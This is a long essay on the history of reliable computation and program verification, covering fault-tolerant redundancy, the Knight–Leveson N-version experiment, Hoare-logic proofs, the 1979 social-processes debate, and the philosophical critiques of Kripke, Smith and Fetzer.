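Edward Moore and Shannon studied an easier case in *Reliable Circuits Using Less Reliable Relays* (1956). A relay contact is a switch that should close when current flows through a coil, but it sometimes closes or stays open when it should not. They replaced each contact with a network of several. The simplest useful network has two parallel branches, each with two contacts in series, and current passes if both contacts in either branch are closed. If each contact closes with probability p, the network closes with probability 2p² − p⁴. Contacts that err once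 in 100 operations then make a network that wrongly closes about twice in 10,000 operations and wrongly stays open about four times in 10,000. Larger networks can make the error rate as small as desired, provided the contacts close more often when they should than when they should not. Neither the 1/6 threshold nor the limit set by the last gate applies, because the contacts are joined by plain wires, which the model assumed to be perfect.

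Von Neumann also assumed that the wiring of his circuits stays as it was built. Péter Gács dropped this assumption in 1986. He considered an infinite row of identical cells, each of which repeatedly computes its next state from its own state and its neighbours', with occasional errors. Gács proved that such a row can store information indefinitely, and compute with it, if faults are independent and rare enough. The cells form blocks that each behave like one cell of a larger and slower row. Those blocks form bigger blocks, and each level repairs damage too extensive for the level below. Faults can also damage the block structure, because it is only a pattern in the cells.

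Whether 1/6 is a limit on von Neumann's method or on every method remained open for nearly forty years. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, recount how it was settled. Nicholas Pippenger proved in 1988 that some limit below 1/2 exists, and in 1991 Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that for three-input gates it is exactly 1/6. Their result is for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman extended it to gates with any odd number k of inputs:

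> limit on ε = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The expression gives 1/6 (16.7 per cent) for three inputs, 23.3 per cent for five and 27.1 per cent for seven. It comes from the same balance as before, and the values rise because a majority vote among more inputs amplifies a small advantage more. The proof relies on the fact that a formula with many inputs must pass at least one of them through a long chain of gates, and so must preserve its value along the chain. If repeated voting cannot preserve a single bit, no other choice of gates can.

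In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the output is better than a coin toss by some fixed amount, for every function and every input. Even so, the theorems rule out the most ambitious form of Gell-Mann and Brueckner's plan, in which every element is right barely more than half the time. A bound by Evans and Schulman, which covers all circuits without feedback, implies that gates that are right 51 per cent of the time would need more than 2,500 inputs each.

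### Faults with a common cause

All these results assume that gates fail independently. Von Neumann called the assumption of a constant, independent ε unrealistic, but set aside the harder problem of doing without it. A gate's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its age or its surroundings, and a fault in one gate may make a fault in another more likely.

A small amount of dependence can undo most of what redundancy gains. If three machines with a perfect voter each fail once in 1,000 runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about 3 times in a million runs. If one in 100 of each machine's failures has a cause that hits all three, such as a dip in the power supply, that adds 10 joint failures per million runs, for a total of about 13. Adding a fourth and fifth machine would remove most of the 3 coincidental failures but none of the 10 with a shared cause.

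Design faults are the extreme case, because every copy of a program shares them and so every copy votes for the same wrong answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, contrasts hardware, which gains substantially from redundancy when its parts wear out independently, with software, for which the same gain cannot be assumed.

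In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and a voter compares the programs' outputs. If the teams make different mistakes, the other versions should outvote any version that fails. Engineers soon used two-version systems for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and for railway signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and so cheaper to test.

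### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to examine up to 100 simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

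John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs. They compared the 241 yes-or-no results of each run with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that a million such unusual radar events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected under independence, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

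About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students independently compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct for exact numbers, but near zero the cosine changes so little that two slightly different angles have the same cosine at the computer's limited precision. It is the same kind of mistake as Bentley's midpoint. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180.

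Versions can fail together even if their programmers don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is tricky, that each programmer has an even chance of getting it wrong, and that nobody gets the rest wrong. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 4 million, but they actually do so on 1 in 4,000. Eckhardt and Larry Lee had developed a general model of this effect in 1985. In their model, the probability that two versions fail together exceeds the probability under independence by the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so independence holds only if every input is equally hard.

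Over several years, Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and without a proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own six-version experiment, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those of any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The six-version study had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures coincided, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Its specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed the algorithms, which in Knight and Leveson's view left less room for diversity.

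Knight and Leveson have the stronger case in this exchange. One of the critics' points has some merit in general: versions that fail with different wrong answers do less harm, because the voter can detect that there is no majority. The Swedish system turned its signals red whenever the two programs disagreed. But each result in the interceptor program is a yes or a no, so two versions that both get a result wrong must give the same answer. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote result by result, as a critic had suggested, and nothing changed. Eckhardt's group at NASA, which included one of the critics, then tested 20 versions of another program on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent.

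Neither study shows that extra versions are useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on average 700 times in a million tests, and three versions with a majority vote failed about 40 times. Voting reduced failures by a factor of nearly 18, but if the versions had failed independently, the voting system would have failed only about once in a million tests. Assuming independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability more than thirtyfold. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested one small program written by students, and that other applications might turn out differently. Measuring the dependence case by case would not solve this problem for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence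 at the reliability such systems require.

The old objection that N-version programming costs too much has weakened. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. These implementations are still of little use as checks on one another if they fail on the same inputs.

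### The forecast of a probabilistic logic

In 1948 von Neumann predicted a logic that would count the steps of a calculation and allow every operation to fail "with low but non-zero probabilities" (quoted in *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*, 2019). The first half came true as computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. People still disagree about the second half.

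One view is that von Neumann was wrong to want to leave yes-or-no logic behind. Gell-Mann said that the practical motive for his work with Brueckner disappeared when very reliable transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which none of them had foreseen. Once a gate could run for years without a fault, most designers could treat it as perfect and keep using yes-or-no logic. This view depends on hardware staying that reliable, and some present-day processors occasionally miscalculate without any warning.

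Others see the prediction fulfilled in error correction. Richard Hamming had published the first practical error-correcting codes in 1950. A common code for computer memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair any single flipped bit. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, an unprotected 64-bit word goes wrong about 64 times in a million, but a protected one fails only when two of its 72 bits flip, about 2.6 times in a billion. The code makes words about 25,000 times more reliable and adds an eighth to the size of the memory, whereas tripling would add twice the original size. Shannon had pointed out the analogy between such codes and von Neumann's problem. Interest in redundant logic also continued after vacuum tubes. In 1964, Pierce's *Redundancy in Computers* explained to readers of *Scientific American* how extra parts can suppress errors.

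Codes solve only part of von Neumann's problem. They suit storage and transmission, where the bits that come out should equal the bits that went in, but computing changes the bits. If a circuit applies AND to two coded words bit by bit, the result is generally not the coded form of the right answer, so the check bits are useless. Most designers have instead relied on good gates for the logic itself. The reliability of those gates may still come partly from von Neumann's principle. A conventional chip represents a bit by the charge of many electrons, and each gate pushes a slightly weak signal back towards a clean 0 or 1, much as the restoring stage does for a bundle of lines.

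Von Neumann's forecast did rather well for engineering but failed for logic, and his own method shows why. To build a multiplexed machine, the designer first draws up the circuit as though every gate were perfect. The designer then counts the operations, divides the acceptable risk by that number, looks up the bundle size, and replaces each gate with its multiplexed version. The first stage is ordinary logic, and probability enters only at the second. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, made the same point about the theory, which has to start from a satisfactory account of computation without noise. Von Neumann himself, in his introduction, called his treatment of error unsatisfactory and ad hoc, and said it fell far short of the thermodynamic theory he wanted.

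This arrangement is convenient for proving things about computers, because a proof about the perfect circuit remains valid while a separate calculation estimates how often the physical circuit departs from it. That estimate requires a measured value of ε and evidence about common causes of failure. A proof can also guard against design faults, which are in the perfect circuit itself and which copying cannot remove, because the proof covers the inputs on which all 27 programmers might go wrong.

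## Program proofs and the objection that nobody reads them, 1967 to 1979

A proof can cover every input of a program at once because it uses statements that are true for all of them, such as "s is the sum of the numbers so far", instead of particular values. Turing showed this on one example in 1949. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts Turing's paper as one of three that started the subject. The other two, from 1967 and 1969, supplied general rules.

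In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), the American computer scientist Robert Floyd attached a statement to each arrow of a program's flowchart. For each command, the prover shows that if the statement on the arrow into it is true before the command runs, the statement on the arrow out of it will be true afterwards. If this holds for every command, each statement is true whenever the program reaches it, however long the program runs. Floyd credited the idea to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, though Perlis later became one of its best-known opponents.

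Tony Hoare, then in Belfast, moved the method from flowcharts to program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P, the precondition, is true before the program Q starts, then R, the postcondition, will be true when it finishes. Proofs rely mainly on two of his rules. The first covers assignments such as `x := x + 1`, which stores a new value in x. To find the precondition, the prover takes the postcondition and replaces x in it with x + 1. So for x ≤ 10 to hold afterwards, x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before. The second covers loops and requires a loop invariant, a statement that stays true through every round of the loop if it was true at the start.

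### Summing the first n integers

This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

> s := 0; i := 0; while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)

The precondition is that n is a non-negative whole number. The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2, the usual formula for the sum. A suitable invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

Before the first round, s and i are both 0, so the invariant becomes 0 = 0, which is always true, and 0 ≤ n, which the precondition guarantees.

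The prover next considers any round that begins with the invariant true and i < n. The invariant will hold after `s := s + i` if s + i = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n hold just before it. To account for the earlier assignment `i := i + 1`, the prover replaces i with i + 1 in these conditions, so the round must start with s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n. The equation follows from s = i(i + 1)/2 by algebra, and the inequality follows from i < n because i and n are whole numbers.

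When the loop stops, i < n is false but i ≤ n is still true. Therefore i = n, and s = n(n + 1)/2.

Hoare's rules establish this only for runs that finish. To prove that a run finishes, Floyd, like Turing, used a quantity that keeps getting smaller and cannot do so forever. In this example the quantity is n − i, which falls by 1 in every round and never goes below 0. Programmers now write much the same annotations for a computer to check, as in a version of Floyd's summing example for the verification tool Why3 (Filliâtre, *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*).

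### Where the ideal machine enters

The algebra in the middle step holds for mathematical integers. On a machine with 32-bit integers, the program gives the right answer up to n = 65,535, where the sum is 2,147,450,880. For n = 65,536, the sum is 32,769 over the limit, and a Java program would return −2,147,450,880.

Hoare knew about this problem. He listed nine axioms of arithmetic that are true of both the unlimited integers and the non-negative numbers in a finite machine. They hold whether the machine stops when a number gets too large, stays at its largest number, or wraps round to zero. Forty years later, Hoare explained in *Retrospective* (2009) that he had wanted axioms weak enough to suit the widely varying hardware of the time.

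A theorem proved from such weak axioms may not guarantee the result that the user wanted. Hoare's illustrative toy machine has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that it wraps round and that n = 3. The loop sets s to 1, then 3, then 2, because 3 + 3 wraps to 2. The correct sum is 6. Yet the postcondition, written without division as 2 × s = n × (n + 1), is true on this machine, because both sides wrap to 0. The theorem holds, but its plus and times signs stand for the machine's operations, so it does not guarantee the ordinary sum. Proving that the program computes the ordinary sum requires an assumption about the size of n. Hoare asked for any such machine-dependent assumption to appear among the program's preconditions.

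The assignment rule also assumes that the hardware works, so that `i := i + 1` changes i and leaves s unchanged. If a stray particle flips the bit of s that represents 1,024, the invariant becomes false, and the error persists through every later round into the final answer. Hoare suggested proving the compiler and the circuit design correct as well, after which confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

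### Why people believe theorems

Hoare expected the rising cost of programming errors to make proofs worthwhile eventually. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs could not make anyone more confident in a program. People believe a theorem, they argued, because others read its proof, rework it and build on it, but program proofs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They added that the specifications of real programs are often about as long as the programs, and that nobody believes the specifications are complete.

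The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already called the 1977 conference version "very ugly" in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. The journal version drew eleven letters, printed together as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), and nine of them broadly supported it. Lipton reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for an anthology of 46 classic papers, and that one of Lewis's colleagues objected to its "polemical overreach".

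"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" had good evidence for its account of mathematics. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, proved contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered its proof only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

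Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI, replied that he did not believe a theorem's correctness "is to be decided by a general election". His reply largely misses the argument, since De Millo and his co-authors were explaining why people become confident of a theorem, not what makes it true. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University gave a better answer in his letter, writing that errors survive in mathematics because mathematicians do not check their proofs by computer. Bertrand Russell had needed three volumes of formal logic to cover elementary arithmetic, and the 1979 paper treated this as the end of the formal approach. Maurer estimated that a computer doing a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages of those volumes in less than two hours.

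Later events in mathematics mostly support Maurer. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on a large amount of computation. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reports that after three years the journal's reviewers believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. Hales responded by starting a project to check it with proof assistants, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. The four-colour theorem also has a computer-checked proof.

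Asperti and his co-authors conclude that a proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why, two jobs that people used to do together. A computer can take over the certifying, but they still want mathematicians to read, criticise and rework proofs, because mistaken proofs have often led to new ideas. Certification may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether a program meets its specification.

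### Proofs too dull to read

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. They argued that nobody would sketch such a proof on a napkin or telephone a colleague about it, and that without readers it could never gain credibility gradually, as a theorem does.

Dijkstra objected that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had merely called program proofs ugly and then concluded that nobody would communicate them. He said researchers exchanged elegant ones all the time. Maurer gave an example of such an exchange. A colleague could not explain why a certain 11-line sorting program always stops, since its position in the list, I, moves both up and down. Maurer had already driven off when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs out of order, and he went back to tell the colleague. U falls only when the program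 swaps two numbers, but a little experimenting led to 2U − I + 99, which falls in every round.

In a reply printed after the letters, the authors said that Maurer had proved their point. He could think about the program while driving because it was short, clean and interesting, and they doubted that he would do the same for the report-writing part of somebody's accounting package. They seem right. Small algorithms do have readers, but most software consists of other code. By the authors' account, user interfaces and error messages make up more than half of a production system.

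Maurer's stronger argument was that nobody has to read the proof, just as nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. Programmers had at first distrusted compilers for much the same reasons. Maurer conceded that formal proofs are long, by his estimate ten to a hundred times as long as informal ones, but saw no need to print them.

De Millo and his co-authors had tried to rule this out with a result about formal logic. A computer able to decide every formula of up to 1,000 bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of protons. Dijkstra and Maurer both replied that nobody needs to decide every formula. Maurer compared the argument to the old mistake of concluding from the halting problem that no program can be proved to halt. The result is also about finding proofs, and checking an existing proof is far easier. Maurer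 expected people to give the verifier at least as much information as there was program text, and users of proof assistants still provide much of the argument themselves.

Readers must then trust the checker instead of the proof. Another letter-writer, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier. Running it on itself would settle nothing, since a faulty verifier might approve itself. The regress remains, but relying on a checker is much better than relying on 20,000 unread lines. The same checker handles every proof, so many people have reason to read it, attack it and rebuild it. It therefore gets the scrutiny that De Millo and his co-authors thought verification could never have, although checkers have turned out to contain errors as well.

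### Programs that change

De Millo and colleagues also argued that even if somebody verified a large program, the proof would soon be out of date, because programs change constantly and altering one line can wreck a system in ways nobody predicts. They saw no reason to expect the proof of one version to help with proving the next, or a large proof to be the sum of small ones.

Maurer called this one of the paper's most important fallacies. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and each proof relies only on the preconditions and postconditions of the subroutines its code calls. If a programmer changes one subroutine but keeps its specification, the other proofs remain valid. Maurer admitted that the method was doubtful for some ways of passing data between subroutines. It also does not help when the specification itself changes.

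In the summing program, for example, someone might replace the loop with `s := n * (n + 1) / 2`. Over mathematical integers, the new version meets the same specification, so every program that uses the result stays correct. On a 32-bit machine, however, the multiplication overflows from n = 46,341, well before the loop would have failed. If the precondition is only that n ≤ 65,535, a proof over 32-bit integers will fail for the new version and reveal the overflow before anyone runs the program.

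The sensitivity of programs to small changes also counts against testing, perhaps even more than against proof. If changing one bit can ruin a program, a slight change to the input may make it fail too, so success on one test is weak evidence that the program will work on similar inputs. The binary search, for example, worked for decades on smaller arrays but failed on larger ones.

### Specifications as long as the program

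Computer checking does much less to answer the objection about specifications. De Millo and colleagues reported that the payroll of the French national railways had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. People write the specification for such a system from informal wishes, and no proof can cover that step. During development they also change the specification and the program to suit each other, so agreement between the two means less than it seems to.

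Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, argued in his letter that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, so verification could show only that two encodings agree, and both might be wrong. The authors added that if the specification were more reliable than the program, people might as well run the specification.

This is true of the payroll, but not in general. Hoare's paper contains a program that divides x by y to give a quotient q and a remainder r. Its postcondition is that x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. The postcondition can't be run, because it contains no method for finding q and r, but it is easy to recognise as a description of division. A proof is most informative when the specification is much simpler than the program. When the specification is a table of 3,000 pay rates, the program is little more than a copy of the table, and mistakes are most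 likely to be in the table itself.

Maurer replied by dividing correctness into two parts. Whether a program meets its specification is a mathematical question, but whether the specification describes what users wanted is not, and in practice mistakes of the second kind are usually more common. For example, a verified program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule that out. Maurer conceded that proof does not catch such mistakes, but defended its value for checking that a program meets its specification.

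How much remains depends on the software. In the same set of letters, Richard Hill, a market-research programmer, quoted a survey of 69 data-processing departments. The departments spent 48 per cent of their staff hours maintaining and improving existing programs, but only 17 per cent of that time on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Even if perfect proofs had eliminated all of those repairs, they would have saved only about 8 per cent of total staff hours. Proofs might also have saved some of the testing of new programs, which Hoare had estimated took more than half of the time spent on many projects.

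Specifications also need not be complete. Asperti and colleagues point out that when De Millo and his co-authors compared a specification to a theorem and a program to its proof, they were unknowingly describing an existing line of research. In some programming languages a type, the label that normally marks a value as a number or a piece of text, can express a whole specification, and the type checker then verifies that the program meets it. Programmers can start with simple types and add detail where it is worth the effort.

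### "VERIFIED" and the *Titanic*

The 1979 paper also warned that once designers believe a program cannot fail, they may remove the precautions against failure, so that the damage is worse when it does fail. De Millo and colleagues called this the *Titanic* effect and gave Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, as an early case. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because errors should not occur in verified programs.

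Maurer answered that the precondition of a verified program states its limits, and that a program can test whether its input is within them. He is right about inputs, but a physical fault can occur after the input has passed the test. In the summing program, a final comparison of s with the formula would catch the flipped bit. Even with a better proof checker, the proof would make that comparison look superfluous, because the comparison can never fail on the ideal machine.

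In support of its main prediction, the 1979 paper pointed out that nobody had ever verified a Cobol system that prints real cheques. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000 but admitted that this was not cost-effective. Thirty years later, Asperti and colleagues judged the predictions "largely refuted". They could cite a verified C compiler and proofs of hardware components and parts of operating systems. These were not easy cases, since the 1979 paper had named compilers and operating systems as having specifications that fill volumes. However, the list included no payroll system, and the work was still slow. By one estimate, it took a week to turn a page of textbook mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

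These examples refute the claim that nobody could verify real software, but they do not meet the authors' challenge, in their reply to the letters, to produce objective evidence that proofs find or prevent errors as effectively as testing does. In 1979 the authors could fairly say that only the verifiers' own testimonials existed, and in 1996 Hoare acknowledged that software had become more reliable than he had expected with little help from proofs. The authors also warned scientists in their paper not to "confuse mathematical models with reality". The philosopher James Fetzer later developed this warning into an argument against program verification that does not depend on whether anyone reads the proofs.

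## Whether a proof can say anything about a physical machine, 1982 to 1991

A better checker makes a proof more credible, but the proof is still about a model. In the 1980s several philosophers asked whether such a proof could establish anything about the physical machine. Ludwig Wittgenstein had touched on the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), remarking that people talk about a machine as if its parts could move in only one way, and forget that they might bend, break off or melt. Ignoring these possibilities is a sensible convention in kinematics, the study of how mechanisms move. The nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux made it a rule of kinematics that machine parts are rigid, although in mechanics their rigidity has to be measured.

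### An adding machine that slips

Saul Kripke built an argument on this remark in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), so its strength does not depend on whether Wittgenstein would have agreed with it.

Kripke's main question was about people. Suppose that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. As Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a sceptic could suggest that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both functions. The sceptic asks what makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

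One answer is that the person works like an adding machine, whose construction determines which function it computes. The lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarise Kripke's two objections, that a machine is finite and that it can break.

A mechanical adder with eight number wheels gives the right sum up to 99,999,999 and drops the leading digit of anything larger, so 60,000,000 + 50,000,000 comes out as 10,000,000. This behaviour fits addition on a machine with too few wheels, but it fits equally well a function that gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 100 million, and infinitely many others that differ only for numbers too large to enter. If the gear that carries from the units to the tens slips, the machine gives 115 for 68 + 57. Most people would call this a malfunction, but a complete physical description of the event would include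 only the slipped gear. Kripke pointed out that a designer could have wanted the gears to slip this way, and for that designer 115 would be correct.

Kripke agreed that people judge malfunctions by the designer's intentions. But if those intentions are needed to decide what a machine computes, the machine alone does not settle the matter. The sceptic's original question also applies to the designer, who has a finite mind and might have meant quus. A computer also has many designers with different intentions. The engineers who designed 32-bit addition meant it to wrap round, while the programmers who used it in binary search meant to compute an average.

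Others reply that a machine computes whatever function it follows under normal operating conditions, much as von Neumann called a relay all-or-none if it behaved that way in normal use. But "normal" is hard to define. If it means the conditions under which the machine adds correctly, the definition is circular. If it means a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees and no worn gears, the definition is not circular, but a new machine with a badly cut gear would count as computing some strange function without fault. The machine also has only eight wheels, so it cannot add numbers that need a ninth at any temperature.

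Engineers agree in practice on what "plus" means, so they can verify things without first refuting the sceptic. They can also avoid the problem of finiteness by writing a finite specification, such as the one for the 8-bit adder, which covers 65,536 pairs of inputs. Kripke's point about breakdown is harder to avoid. A chip that gives the right answer for all 65,536 pairs today may still give a wrong one tomorrow, and that answer is wrong only by comparison with a specification that somebody chose.

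### Miscomputation

Philosophers later used the term "miscomputation" for cases in which a computing system departs from what it should compute. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) classified these cases by the level at which the error arises, from the specification through the algorithm and the program text to the physical run. They argued that an ordinary malfunction, such as a part breaking, is only one kind of miscomputation.

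The overflow in Java's binary search was an error in the program but not in the processor. Kripke's question of whose intention counts therefore has different answers for the program and the processor.

In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), the two philosophers and Luciano Floridi drew a further distinction. An artefact "dysfunctions" when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, as a car does when its brakes wear out. It "misfunctions" when it does its job but also has unwanted effects. They argued that software as a type, meaning the design that all copies share, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. A worn brake no longer matches the car's design, but a copy of a program does exactly what its text determines unless the hardware fails. This is close to the distinction between design faults and physical faults. It supports the division of labour in which proof deals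 with design faults and engineering with physical ones, but it does not help anyone decide what the program ought to do.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe it. Tension between the two countries was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the moon, which had risen. Engineers then tried to override the false alarm but failed at first, because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

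Brian Cantwell Smith took this story for *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) from newspaper reports collected in a 1972 book. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford University, wrote the paper for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war. The United States was then planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. By Smith's account, researchers could then prove the correctness of programs of up to several hundred lines. But he asked whether a proof would have helped in 1960 even if one had been available.

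The moon can look like a missile to a radar, perhaps because of how the radar times echoes. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from an object 4,000 kilometres away takes less than 0.03 seconds. If a radar times each echo from its most recent pulse, a late echo of an earlier pulse can seem to come from something nearby. A program that raises the alarm whenever echoes match a certain pattern might meet its specification and still report the moon as a missile.

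The classification of the mistake depends on how the specification is worded. If the specification mentions only echoes, the mistake is a requirement gap, because people wanted to know about missiles. If it mentions missiles, the proof needs an assumption about what causes echoes, and that assumption is false if the model leaves out the moon. Smith described how the wording tends to drift. The people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a wire. A statement about the wire is much easier to prove than one about an attack, but much less useful.

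Smith distinguished a program's relationship to a model from the model's relationship to the world. Proofs cover only the first. He thought there was no theory of the second, and he called it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to describe their proofs as proofs of correctness. He proposed the term "relative consistency" instead, since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

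Smith illustrated this with a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. The programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. If the specification also rules out negative numbers, no program can meet it for 13, which is prime, though Smith did not mention this problem. Someone trying to prove the program correct would discover this last mistake, because the proof would be impossible. The first two mistakes would not prevent a proof, although Smith observed that writing one often reveals such mistakes.

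"Relative consistency" is an accurate term, but it understates what some proofs show. Smith described specifications as very much like programs and just as prone to error, which is true of the specification for a payroll program but not of the one for Hoare's division program.

Smith's claim that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world is also too sweeping for some parts of a computer. Engineers can measure whether a resistor stays within 10 per cent of its design value, and von Neumann had explained how a proof can use that limit. They have no comparable way to list everything that might reflect a radar signal. Smith expected models to work better in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd had called systematic domains, and gave warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport as examples.

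Simulation would not have revealed the moon either, because programmers calculate the echoes in a simulated attack from their own model of the sky, which includes a moon only if they thought of it. Smith concluded that the only way to test the model was to use the system in its real surroundings, and that nobody could safely test a missile shield that way. He suggested negotiating treaties to slow weapons systems down so that people had time to notice such mistakes. People had noticed the mistake in 1960, and they did so again in two later American false alarms. In one, a standby computer went into service with a training tape still mounted. In the other, a faulty chip put random digits into a count of incoming missiles.

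### Fetzer's argument

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". He largely set aside De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument that nobody reads program proofs. His own objection would apply even if people read the proofs and found no mistakes.

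Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reported a summary of Fetzer's argument by three of his critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but impossible for programs, which machines can execute.
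3. Fruitless attempts to guarantee the reliability of programs therefore have little to offer and could do a lot of harm.

Fetzer accepted this as a reasonable summary, provided that the first premise stood for the view of verification's supporters.

The second premise rests on a distinction between two things that people call a program. To Fetzer, an algorithm was a logical structure, while a program was "a causal model of a logical structure", as quoted in the student project *Philosophical Interests in Program Verification*. For example, a program that adds up numbers might contain the instruction `s := s + i`. As a step in an algorithm, it replaces s with s + i by definition. Loaded into a computer, it is a pattern of electric charges that causes other charges to change, and the result depends on the wiring, the temperature and the power supply. People can learn about causes only from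 experience, which never gives the certainty of a mathematical deduction. Fetzer concluded that the certainty of a proof applies only to the algorithm, and that verification seemed to guarantee more only because the word "program" is used for both.

*The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws a similar contrast between abstract and physical machines. A program that monitors somebody's heart rate is useless without a physical device, which, unlike an abstract machine, can overheat or explode.

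### "The Gang of Ten"

*Communications of the ACM*, which had published Fetzer's paper, soon printed an angry letter from ten researchers, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called the paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for printing it. One of the ten was Nancy Leveson, who had tested the independence of program versions with John Knight. The researchers complained that no published work claimed an absolute guarantee about how a program would run on hardware, and accused Fetzer of ignoring proofs about compilers, operating systems and circuits.

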